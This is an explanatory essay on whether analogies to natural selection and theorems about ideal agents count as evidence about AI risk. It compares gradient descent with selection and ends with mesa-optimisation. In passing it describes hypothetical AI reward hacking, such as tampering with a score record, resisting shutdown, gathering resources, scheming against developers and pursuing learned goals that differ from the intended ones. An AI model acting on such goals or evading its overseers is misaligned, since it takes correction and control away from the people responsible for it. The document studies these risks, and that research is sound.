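# Evolution analogies and ideal-agent models in arguments about AI risk

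## What the critics object to, and how analogies and ideal models are tested

Researchers who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect that very capable systems may pursue goals their makers never intended, and that people may then be unable to stop them. No one can yet study a machine that outperforms people at everything, so these researchers rely partly on indirect evidence. Much of it comes from biology. Natural selection favoured genes that spread copies of themselves, yet the humans it produced use contraception and care about many things besides offspring. Training a machine to score well on one measure might likewise produce a machine that pursues a different goal. Theorists also use mathematics to describe an ideal agent, with perfectly consistent preferences and unlimited computing power, and derive that it would, for instance, gather resources or resist attempts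 to switch it off.

Evolution analogies draw on what happened in a different system, and theorems about ideal agents apply only to systems with certain properties. Critics argue that neither can count as evidence about an AI system until someone shows that the system has the mechanism behind the biological result or the property the theorem assumes. They think writers on AI risk have mostly skipped that step.

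Defenders reply that we have to rely partly on theory while direct evidence is missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. According to the report, the evidence on risks from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Other fields are in a similar position. Archaeologists who found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru could not ask the potters about them, so they looked at present-day Peruvian potters, who use such marks to tell their work apart when several of them share a kiln. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out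 that analogy may be the only way to reach a conclusion in cases like this. How strongly an analogy supports its conclusion depends on details that researchers can check.

### Where the objection comes from

Steven Byrnes made an early and precise version of this objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can learn whatever a person can. Byrnes broke the evolution analogy into three assumptions. The first is that people run an "outer" algorithm, such as gradient descent (the standard method for training neural networks), which searches for an "inner" one. The second is that the outer algorithm does the real design work, so the engineers cannot explain the inner algorithm it finds. The third is that the inner algorithm alone is the intelligent system, just as a person can answer a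 question without any further natural selection.

Byrnes expected the route to AGI to break at least one of these assumptions. He preferred to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, and a person's learning over a lifetime with the training run. His essay is therefore partly a forecast about engineering. The success of language models counts against that forecast, because gradient descent finds the rules these models follow, nobody can fully explain those rules, and the finished model answers on its own. Byrnes had already granted that one could describe GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as a learning algorithm found by an automated search, but he doubted that this type of learning would be enough for AGI.

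In 2022 and 2023, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), extended the objection by arguing that the way people acquire values during their lives is a better guide to machine learning than evolution is. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) used the objection against predictions of a sudden leap in AI capability. Matthew Barnett applied it to AI analogies in general in 2024, the company Mechanize adopted it in 2025, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, made a related point in 2026.

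Turner's complaint is the most pointed of these. He reread *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of the danger, lists reasons to expect catastrophe. Turner came away more optimistic because he now thought that many of the classic arguments were "secretly vague analogies and intuitions about evolution". Readers can check whether an explicit analogy holds, but they may not notice there is an analogy to check when the same intuition is presented as a general claim about what training does.

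Turner found the same fault in arguments that never mention biology. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Writers on AI risk cite the boat as an early case of "reward hacking", and use the same term for a future system that would tamper with the record of its own score. Turner objects that the causes differ, because training directly reinforced the boat for circling, whereas the future system would pursue its score without ever having been reinforced for tampering. The shared name makes the boat look like evidence that a future system would tamper, but it is weak evidence at best.

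Turner did not argue that alignment is easy, and his claim excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. He also said that he worries about people who build such systems and set them to work on large projects. Much current practice now falls within that exclusion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use, and developers are building more capable agents that plan, use tools and pursue goals with little oversight. If Turner is right that a given argument is invalid, these changes do not make it valid, but the reassurance he drew from its failure applies to fewer of the systems that companies now build.

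### How developers make a language model

Checking a comparison against a real language model requires knowing how the model is trained. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a parameter or weight. Before training, the weights are random and the network's output is meaningless.

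In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. A formula then measures its error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that really followed. If that probability was 0.25, the error is about 1.39; at 0.5 the error falls to 0.69. Gradient descent works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

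new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that parameter)

The procedure changes all the parameters together, then repeats with new text. Developers run it on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They choose the text, the structure of the network and the measure of error, but they do not write the rules the finished network uses to continue a text. Those rules are encoded in the parameters, and researchers can only partly interpret them.

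Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers may train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and the training procedure changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can reflect human preferences between answers, or an automatic check that a mathematical result is correct or that code works. In the simplest version, the size of each parameter change is proportional to the reward. Reward thus steers changes to the network, and whether the resulting network would want reward is a separate question.

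Developers then combine the model with other software, such as filters, a chat window, web access, and "scaffolding" that lets it plan and use tools. After release, the model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, though developers often train it further and issue a new version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main gap in the evidence here is limited public knowledge of how companies develop, evaluate and use their most advanced models. This secrecy hampers critics and defenders equally, because both are comparing something familiar with a system when much of the detail about it is private.

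### When an analogy is good evidence

An argument from analogy uses a familiar thing, the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The two are alike in some known respects and the source has a further feature, so the target probably or possibly has it too. Such an argument can't be judged by counting likenesses and differences, because many likenesses are irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do.

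Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test in 1966. The source and target must resemble each other in observable ways, a causal link in the source must connect the shared features to the inferred one, and the target must not have been shown to lack anything essential to that link. Paul Bartha, who has written at length on analogical arguments, found these conditions too narrow. Benjamin Franklin, for example, saw that metal points attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory and correctly predicted that they would attract lightning too. He could list twelve properties that lightning and the fluid shared, but he knew of no causal link between any of them and the attraction to points. Bartha therefore requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the inferred feature. There must also be reason to think that the same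 kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

Galileo's analogy between the Earth and the Moon passes the test easily. In 1610, through his telescope, he saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth the rising sun lights mountain tops while the land around them is still dark, so he inferred that the Moon has mountains too. The link in the source is geometric, since light travels in straight lines and reaches high ground first. Earth and Moon differ in size, air and water, but these differences don't change how a straight ray reaches a peak. The same geometry can be used to calculate a peak's height. If a peak of height *h* catches the light at a distance *d* beyond the edge, on a globe of radius *R*, then (*R* + *h*)² = *R*² + *d*². With a radius of 1,000 miles and a distance of 100,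 roughly the values Galileo used, the peak is about five miles high.

In 1785, Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument from a longer list of similarities. He reasoned that the other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun, get their light from it and rotate, and several have moons. Nobody knew of any connection between having a moon and supporting life. John Stuart Mill seems to have dismissed the argument because people knew so little about what else life might need. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, judged it less harshly because Reid had claimed only that the idea was not unreasonable.

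The evolution argument about AI has the same form. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay against it, sets it out in three steps: evolution resembles the error measure that developers train a model to minimise; humans do not want to minimise that error; therefore AI systems will not want to minimise theirs. Bartha's first condition requires defenders of the argument to explain why humans ended up with other desires. One possible explanation is that natural selection could act only on genes and could not correct a brain's thoughts directly. Another is that the ancestral environment never separated the desire for sex from its usual result, reproduction. These explanations lead to different predictions about machines, and until a defender picks one, no one can say which differences between evolution and gradient descent matter.

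The same holds for critics, who often answer with a list of differences. A difference damages the analogy only if it interferes with the link the analogy relies on. For example, the hostile essay's author notes that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but concedes that the argument can be rebuilt using an error measure instead, so this difference is harmless.

An analogy can also support one conclusion but not another. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones, and this analogy guided the theory of how heat spreads through solids. They later found that heat, unlike the supposed fluid, is not conserved. Under Hesse's test, the analogy then fails because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Bartha objects that which features are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn.

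### Friction, spherical cows and ideal agents

Critics of ideal-agent models use "spherical cow" as an insult, after an old joke in which a dairy farmer asks a physicist how to get more milk and gets a solution that works for spherical cows in a vacuum. But physicists constantly make assumptions of this kind, with good results. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as the deliberate introduction of distortion into a theory. The test is whether a conclusion depends on the distortion. John Earman, a philosopher of physics, made this a rule that an effect is not real if it disappears when the idealisation is removed.

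A pendulum shows how the rule works. A model without friction implies that the time of each swing depends only on the pendulum's length and on gravity (for small swings), and that the pendulum never stops. Adding enough friction to halve the width of the swing after about eleven swings lengthens the time of each swing by about 0.005 per cent, so the first conclusion still holds almost exactly. The second is false with any friction at all. Calling a model "idealised" is therefore not enough to reject a conclusion drawn from it, because the idealisation may affect some conclusions and barely change others.

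A larger example from physics is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which treats the nucleus as immovable and ignores relativity. It still predicted the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of the light hydrogen gives off, close to its measured value. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, describe what happened when Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model in 1916. The energy levels shifted slightly, the shifts matched fine details of the hydrogen spectrum, and for slow electrons the equations reduced to Bohr's. The electron in the lowest orbit moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light, and the corrections depend on the square of that fraction, so they are only around one part in 19,000. Bohr's main result did not depend on leaving relativity out, although physicists later gave up his model for other reasons.

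By contrast, Albert Einstein's static universe, which Luo and Chua list among the failures, was eternal and unchanging only because of an exact balance. In 1917 Einstein offset the pull of gravity with a constant repulsion, Λ, so that a perfectly uniform universe would neither grow nor shrink. In suitable units, the acceleration of its size is proportional to Λ − 4π*Gρ*, where *G* is the strength of gravity and *ρ* the density of matter, so the balance holds only when the two terms are equal. If the universe expands even slightly, its density drops, repulsion exceeds gravity, and the expansion speeds up, while a slight contraction leads to collapse.

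Some philosophers think Earman's rule is too demanding. Scientists never have a complete description of the world to return to, and Angela Potochnik has argued that they keep some idealisations permanently because they have no interest in removing them. Luo and Chua agree that nobody can remove every distortion, but they answer that scientists can still replace a model with a somewhat more realistic one, see whether the result holds, and so learn where the first model applies. That standard is fair for AI as well. Defenders of an ideal-agent argument need to show that their conclusion holds for an agent with limited computation and somewhat inconsistent preferences, but they need not simulate a whole neural network.

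Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that arguments about ideal agents carry over to real systems. One version of the risk argument assumes an agent that always chooses whatever best serves a fixed scale of value, and so can use any resource it can get. Grace points out that no physical system can do the computation this requires, so every real system is at most an approximation. She imagines a system made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", that reliably tidies a house. It does not look for new ways to tidy, and it has no drive to acquire resources or push to become more consistent. But Grace places real systems on a spectrum, and remarks that humans, though far from the ideal, are already close enough to it to be alarming. Her example shows that useful behaviour does not require an ideal agent, but it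 does not establish where on the spectrum the systems that companies want to build will fall.

Defenders can also argue that the ideal agent is a legitimate kind of idealisation. *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, 2014) distinguishes three kinds, each with its own justification. Galilean idealisation simplifies a problem to make it solvable, and the scientist expects to restore the details later. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that matter most. The multiple-models approach uses several incompatible models of one thing, each good for a different purpose. Defenders who treat the ideal agent as a minimalist model would say that consistent pursuit of a goal is the main cause of what a capable system does, and the rest is detail. Biologists do the same when they explain a trait by natural selection alone and ignore migration between populations and random changes in gene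 frequency. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* reports a view on which such a model explains the trait if selection made the difference and the omitted factors did not. Experiments are needed to determine whether consistent goals make the difference in language models.

### Three uses of an analogy

People bring up evolution, chimpanzees or viruses for several purposes, and a comparison that serves one may be useless for another. Some comparisons are meant to show that something can happen, and one genuine case is enough to show this. If natural selection optimised for reproduction and produced creatures that want other things, then a process that optimises for one result can produce a mind with different aims. Other comparisons only illustrate a claim, as when a teacher explains electric current by comparing it to water in a pipe. They help people understand the claim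 but do not support it.

Estimating how likely an outcome is requires much more, either a mechanism that operates in both the source and the target, as in Galileo's case, or a fair sample of comparable cases in which to count how often the outcome occurs. Human evolution is only one case, and a writer who picks it because it ended in a mismatch has not taken a sample. The critics object mainly to using the analogy to estimate likelihood. Most of them accept that training could in principle produce a machine with unintended goals, but deny that the comparison with evolution is a reason to expect one.

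In practice people mix these uses, partly because the word "plausible" covers more than one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between an idea that is plausible because it has some degree of probability and one that is plausible because it deserves investigation. Charles Darwin was careful about this distinction. He wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", so he took it as a reason to test whether natural selection explained a large number of facts.

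Turner makes much the same distinction about policy. He wants researchers to keep testing models for signs of scheming against their developers, and he thinks it reasonable to require decisive countermeasures if anyone observes a system seeking power on its own. He opposes laws that treat such behaviour as probable before anyone has seen it. A defender can answer that this depends on the stakes. If the harm would be large and irreversible, the possibility may justify expensive precautions even when nobody can estimate its probability, so the modest claim that it can happen would support more policy than Turner allows.

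## Does gradient descent work like natural selection?

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve something through many small changes, with no plan for where the changes will lead. Biologists and machine-learning researchers each have a short equation for a single step, so we can run both processes on the same numbers.

### One step of each process

In symbols, the gradient-descent rule is

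Δ*θ* = −*η* ∇*L*

Here *θ* is the list of the network's parameters, Δ means "change in", *η* is the step size, or learning rate, and *L* is the error, or loss. The gradient, ∇*L*, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter.

Biologists predict the effect of one generation of selection with an equation named after Russell Lande:

Δ*z̄* = **G***β*

The list *z̄* holds the population's average value for each trait. The selection gradient, *β*, is a list of slopes, one for each trait. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines each slope as the derivative of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to that trait's average, so it measures how fast reproductive success would rise if the average increased. The genetic covariance matrix, **G**, is a square table of numbers. Its diagonal entries give the amount of inherited variation in each trait, and the other entries show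 how strongly animals inherit two traits together.

In a hypothetical herd, deer differ in running speed and fat reserves. Extra speed increases reproduction a lot and extra fat increases it a little, so *β* is (0.4, 0.1). The genes that make a deer fast also tend to make it lean, so the rows of **G** are (0.5, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.4). The network used for comparison has two parameters, a loss with the opposite slopes, (−0.4, −0.1), and a learning rate of 0.5.

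| | Selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| First quantity (speed) | (0.5 × 0.4) + (−0.3 × 0.1) = 0.17 | −0.5 × −0.4 = 0.20 |
| Second quantity (fat) | (−0.3 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.1) = −0.08 | −0.5 × −0.1 = 0.05 |

Gradient descent raises both quantities in proportion to their slopes, but selection makes the deer faster and thinner, even though more fat would have helped them. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* explains how to separate the direct response to selection on a trait from the indirect response to selection on correlated traits. In the deer, selection on fat itself adds 0.04 to fat, while selection on speed takes away 0.12. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, traits in nature often fail to change, or change in the opposite direction to the one predicted, because they are correlated with traits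 that nobody measured.

In the example, selection moves the herd about 39 degrees away from the direction of fastest improvement, which is a real but modest difference from plain gradient descent. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both processes as a force (the slopes) multiplied by a "metric" (a matrix that rescales the slopes), plus optional terms for momentum and noise. For selection, the metric is the covariance matrix. For plain gradient descent, the metric rescales every parameter's slope by the same constant, with no links between parameters. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each parameter's slope separately and adds momentum, so it also departs from the steepest path.

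Frank also points out that natural processes set the metric in biology, whereas engineers choose it in machine learning. Strong selection uses up the variation it acts on, so the response slows until mutation or another process restores that variation. Gradient descent doesn't depend on a stock of variation that can run out. Frank describes his law as a way of dividing any change into parts, "not an empirical hypothesis". The shared notation is therefore no reason to expect a trained network to resemble an evolved animal.

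### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger result, proving that a simple form of evolution turns into gradient descent when mutations are very small. The procedure starts with a single network and repeatedly mutates it by adding a small random number to every parameter. If the loss does not rise, the mutated network replaces the old one. If the loss rises by Δ*L*, it does so only with probability e^(−*k*Δ*L*), where *k* sets how strict the test is. On average, the parameters follow gradient descent with a learning rate of *kσ*²/2, where *σ* is the typical size of a mutation.

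The arithmetic for one parameter shows why. Suppose the loss has a slope of 2, *k* is 1, and mutations of +0.01 and −0.01 are equally likely. The procedure always accepts the downward mutation. The upward one raises the loss by 0.02, so the procedure accepts it with probability e^(−0.02), or about 0.98. The average move is about −0.000099, while the formula gives −0.0001. With mutations ten times larger, the average is −0.0091 and the formula gives −0.01, so the match gets worse as mutations grow. The procedure moves the parameter down the slope on average without ever calculating the slope. Whitelam and colleagues also saw the match in simulations of shallow and deep networks with mutations of ordinary size.

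Their proof covers one network at a time and excludes more complicated schemes, such as populations of networks that exchange information. A similar proof exists for a model of natural selection, but it requires six conditions. Fitness must depend on the genome in a way that never changes. The genome must be a fixed list of quantities that can vary continuously. Mutations must be equally likely in every direction and vanishingly small. The population must have only one or two individuals, and no genes may pass between lineages.

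Real selection breaks all six conditions to some degree. A deer's fitness depends on wolves and other deer, which are also evolving, so selection on deer is more like training a game-playing program against copies of itself than lowering a fixed loss. A second version of the proof drops the last two conditions and allows a large population, as long as its members mix their genes so thoroughly that every mutation eventually spreads to all of them or disappears. This requirement rules out the formation of new species.

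Sceptics object to calling this an equivalence, partly because the randomness differs. Developers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Suppose two parameters have slopes that average to zero over all the data but always rise and fall together on any single example. Training on batches will then always move them together, whereas random mutation is just as likely to push them apart. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic credit batch noise with helping networks find solutions that work beyond the examples in the batch, so the kind of noise may affect what a network learns. The selection proof's author replies that a less simplified model, in which environments vary, would produce correlated changes too.

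Another complaint is that plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope, while the selection proof guarantees only that steeper slopes have a stronger effect. How much stronger depends on how selection works. In the results of Whitelam and colleagues, a probabilistic rule gives a constant learning rate, but a rule that rejects every harmful mutation produces an average step of the same length on gentle and steep slopes.

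Populations can also split. If many slightly different networks spread out over a complicated loss surface, sceptics expect them to separate into groups and resemble many training runs instead of one. The proof's author agrees that speciation distinguishes natural selection from gradient descent, but thinks it matters little for what people want to learn from the comparison.

Sceptics add that the result is less surprising than it looks, because fitness is the only thing in the model that distinguishes one direction from another, so any average movement has to follow the slope of fitness. If following the slope on average were enough, nearly every method that makes small local improvements would count as gradient descent.

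The author defends very simplified models by arguing that such models have been useful before. He cites a textbook model by the physicist David MacKay of why sex evolved, which is even simpler and which many readers find illuminating. He also points out that engineers constantly alter step sizes and add momentum, and he doubts that such details affect the conclusions people draw from evolution. The main critic replies that this depends on the conclusion, which the author had not specified. The critic is right about this. The proof supports the claim that selection with small mutations climbs the local slope of fitness, but it does not show which of many equally successful networks or animals the process will reach, and these can behave differently in new situations.

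### What happens in language models

Researchers can now compare the two kinds of training on real language models. In "evolution strategies", a program makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each one, and shifts the model's parameters towards the copies that did well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method to adjust all the billions of parameters in each model. They reported better results than standard reinforcement learning and called the approach "fundamentally different".

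Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that uses gradients, on two small models and four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. The two methods scored within about four percentage points of each other in seven of the eight comparisons, with GRPO usually slightly ahead. In the eighth, evolution strategies scored 15.2 per cent and GRPO scored 37.6 per cent.

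The resulting networks differed much more than the scores did. When one model was trained on an arithmetic puzzle with evolution strategies, its score on an older test of everyday reasoning gradually fell to about 10 per cent below its best. The same model kept its score when trained with GRPO. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times further from their starting values than GRPO had. GRPO left roughly 95 per cent of the parameters almost unchanged.

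The GRPO runs included a penalty for straying from the original model, which may explain part of this gap, and Abdi and colleagues tested forgetting on only one task. Evolution strategies are also an engineered method that repeatedly merges its population back into a single model. Still, the experiment shows that two training methods can reach similar scores while changing a model in very different ways, as one would expect from the sceptics' argument.

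In the experiment by Abdi and colleagues, the gradient method made the narrower changes and preserved the older ability. This also counts against one proposed contrast between gradient descent and natural selection. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes training as a single round of selection, in which gradient descent strengthens useful patterns among the random starting weights but cannot create new variation on top of what it has built. On this account, training in a new direction affects the entire network and disrupts its existing abilities.

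Some biologists would object to calling gradient descent selection, because mutations arise regardless of whether they help, while the gradient points towards improvement. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) compares gradient descent with selective breeding, in which people steer the variation among offspring. Breeding is not natural selection, but it still meets the standard conditions for evolution by selection.

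### Genes specify a learner

The equations leave out what the changing quantities do. A network's parameters directly determine how it turns an input into an output. A deer's genes help build a body and a brain, and the brain then learns from experience. This is two-level optimisation, in which a slow outer process shapes a faster learner:

- Outer level: change the genome *g* to raise the fitness of the adult animal.
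- Inner level: experience *e* shapes the brain, giving an adult brain *b*(*g*, *e*).

Selection can change *b* only by changing *g*. Gradient descent changes *θ*, the working network itself, at every step.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope describes what happens in one generation of animals. Together they perform billions of steps of learning, but when they die, what they learned is lost. Differences in reproduction slightly alter the mix of traits in the next generation, which has to start learning again. Pope argues that this loss explains why human capabilities jumped in a way that AI capabilities need not. The critics also hope that, because gradient descent is more direct, people can control an AI's values more closely than evolution controlled ours.

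How much this difference matters depends on how much of an adult mind the genes specify. In a reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), Steven Byrnes restated his view that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its structure and its rewards. He contrasted this with the view of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. If they are right, selection shaped the adult mind more directly, which makes it more like gradient descent. Byrnes placed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares closer to the psychologists' view.

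Language models may also learn at two levels. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares training with evolution, and a person's learning with what a model learns from the text in front of it while its parameters stay fixed. Training and evolution are both slow and need vast amounts of experience, whereas a person or a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples. The comparison is weaker at the start of life. Buckman concedes that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby, perhaps because training stores more in the parameters than evolution stores in DNA. By then, gradient descent has given the model knowledge and habits as well as an ability to learn.

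Post-training can add another indirect step. Developers sometimes train a separate model to predict human preferences and use its scores as rewards. This reward model works somewhat like an animal's inborn drives, and its mistakes affect every model trained with it.

Researchers can deliberately combine evolution and learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes experiments where a genetic algorithm selected the starting state of artificial networks before gradient descent trained them. The evolved starting states changed the course of learning and sped it up. Developers normally start a language model from random weights, so no comparable selection stage precedes its pretraining, apart from the engineers' design choices.

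### How much each process can store

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that human DNA can hold about 750 megabytes. It has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits (yes-or-no choices) to record, for a total of 6 billion bits. Much of the sequence is repetitive. They estimate that natural selection could add only a handful of bits per generation.

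A rough calculation shows why the rate is so low. If a pair of animals has eight young and two survive to breed, selection has picked one in four, or two bits of information per surviving animal. Luck partly determines which ones survive. Survival also depends on the whole animal, so it does not show which of its thousands of genes helped. Gradient descent computes a slope for every parameter from each batch of text, which is about 405 billion slopes for Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B. The slopes are not independent pieces of information, but they specify in detail how to change the model.

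At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times the size of the genome. The ratio compares storage space, not useful knowledge. One reader of Buckman's essay argued that engineers use so many parameters partly because this makes the calculations easier to run in parallel, and that the essential network inside is probably much smaller.

Yudkowsky and Soares think selection favoured simple, general solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does, because the genome can hold so little information. Genes could not encode a complete guide to deceiving other people, for instance, whereas a network can store a huge number of specific conversational patterns. But selection has the advantage of being able to try different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent only adjusts the parameters of a structure that engineers have fixed.

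That structure limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it takes at most around 500 steps to produce each piece of text. Critics of the evolution comparison argue that a mutation can lead to a brain that performs far longer chains of computation, so what evolved easily is a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce. But the limit applies only to each piece of text, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that newer "reasoning" models can do much longer computations by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. They too advise caution with general biological analogies, because gradient descent differs so much from natural selection.

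### Has the comparison predicted anything besides danger?

Critics have asked what else the comparison with evolution has predicted about neural networks. They argue that it plays no part in the mathematical theories of how networks learn and cannot explain why one variant of gradient descent works better than another. Defenders answered with a list of parallels of varying quality.

Some comparisons between gradient descent and natural selection are loose but sound. A species adapted to one habitat may do badly elsewhere, just as a network can fit its training examples too closely and fail on new ones. A species in a new environment may lose structures it no longer needs, and a network trained on a second task often loses its ability on the first. The comparison doesn't show how much ability the network will lose, though, and Abdi and colleagues found that the amount depended heavily on the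 training method.

The parallel with antibiotic resistance is more specific. Resistant bacteria tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when no antibiotic is present, and networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs generally perform worse overall. Resistance may have a drawback in both cases, but defenders of the analogy did not show that the drawback arises in the same way.

Other examples held up less well when questioned. Defenders said that learning rates, like mutation rates, work best within a broad range. Critics replied that developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and said they knew of no such schedule in evolution. A defender then suggested that more complex organisms have lower mutation rates, so a network should need smaller steps as it becomes more complex. That explanation is possible, but he offered it only after the critics objected, and he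 did not know whether lower rates would still be best for a model whose complexity stayed the same.

Defenders also compared "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to solve new problems after long training, with bursts of change in the fossil record. Critics objected that those bursts come from changing conditions, while grokking occurs on unchanging data. One defender moved this example to his list of more tenuous ones.

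Critics said that brains have been a better source of ideas for machine learning than evolution, having inspired image-processing networks and the replay of stored experiences in reinforcement learning. They knew of no comparable advance inspired by evolution. A defender answered that this comparison is unfair, because evolution might correctly suggest general facts that nobody would publish as an invention. Some inventions can now be credited to evolution too, including the evolution strategies used on language models. *Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization* (2026) treats the gradient as selective pressure, observes that ordinary training lacks competition, and proposes a method in which training examples compete. But inspiring a useful algorithm is different from correctly predicting how existing networks behave.

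Defenders of the analogy concede that specific knowledge of machine learning easily outweighs it, and they rely on the analogy mainly where such knowledge is missing. They add that humans are the only human-level agents anyone has been able to study, and that natural selection is the only process known to have produced such agents. Some use evolution only to point out ways training might produce unwanted goals, and then argue from what is known about training. That argument does not require gradient descent to resemble natural selection, and is not strengthened by any resemblance.

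## Human desires and reproductive fitness

Most writers who use evolution to argue that AI will acquire unwanted goals rely on the fact that people do not try to spread their genes as widely as possible. Biologists measure success at spreading genes by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how far an organism's traits spread copies of its genes through its own offspring and its relatives' offspring. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece carries a quarter of her aunt's. Helping a sister raise two extra children therefore counts for as much as having one more of one's own, but hardly anyone plans a family on this basis.

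### The argument from sugar and sex

Chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) turns this fact into an argument about machines. The chapter's title, which also heads the online *Resources for Chapter 4*, is "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares gave a short version on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes only for their effect on fitness.
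2. Human brains did not come to want fitness itself. They acquired substitutes, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, which led to survival and children in the conditions our ancestors lived in.
3. New technology separated the substitutes from fitness. People can now buy sweets with little food value and have sex without having children.
4. Training likewise favours a network only for its score. An AI will therefore acquire substitutes that happened to produce good scores, and once it has new abilities it will pursue them in ways its makers never wanted.

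Soares emphasizes technological change most. A taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, and the small difference between wanting such food and wanting health did little harm until fast food and Oreos appeared.

Yudkowsky had described the biological half of the argument years earlier, in *Thou Art Godshatter*. He imagined creatures who cared purely about fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, eat only because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and refuse candy as soon as it became harmful. He explained that selection did not produce such creatures because a mind that reasons well enough about consequences is hard to build.

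*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage from the book that distinguishes what executives imagine they are ordering from what the AI is actually trained to do, which motives it develops, and how it fulfils those motives once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Because this is a claim about likelihood, it needs a mechanism that works in both evolution and AI training.

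### Why a learner would acquire substitutes

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out a technical argument similar to the book's. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most neural networks may be like the bottle cap. But if gradient descent finds a network that does its own searching, there are two optimisers. The paper calls the inner one, the network, a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below". In its biological example, evolution is the outer process and the human brain is the inner optimiser.

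The two objectives can differ because training judges only behaviour. In a simplified form of their notation:

- Training picks the parameters *θ* that maximise *O*_base(*π_θ*), where *π_θ* is the network's behaviour.
- The network picks the behaviour *π* that maximises *O*_mesa(*π*).

The inner objective, *O*_mesa, does not appear in the first line. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program learning to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Suppose one network seeks doors, another seeks red things, and both reach the door in all 100 training mazes. Their scores are identical, so the score does not favour the door-seeker. In 100 new mazes with blue doors and a few red objects, the door-seeker still succeeds every time, while the other network navigates capably to the red objects instead.

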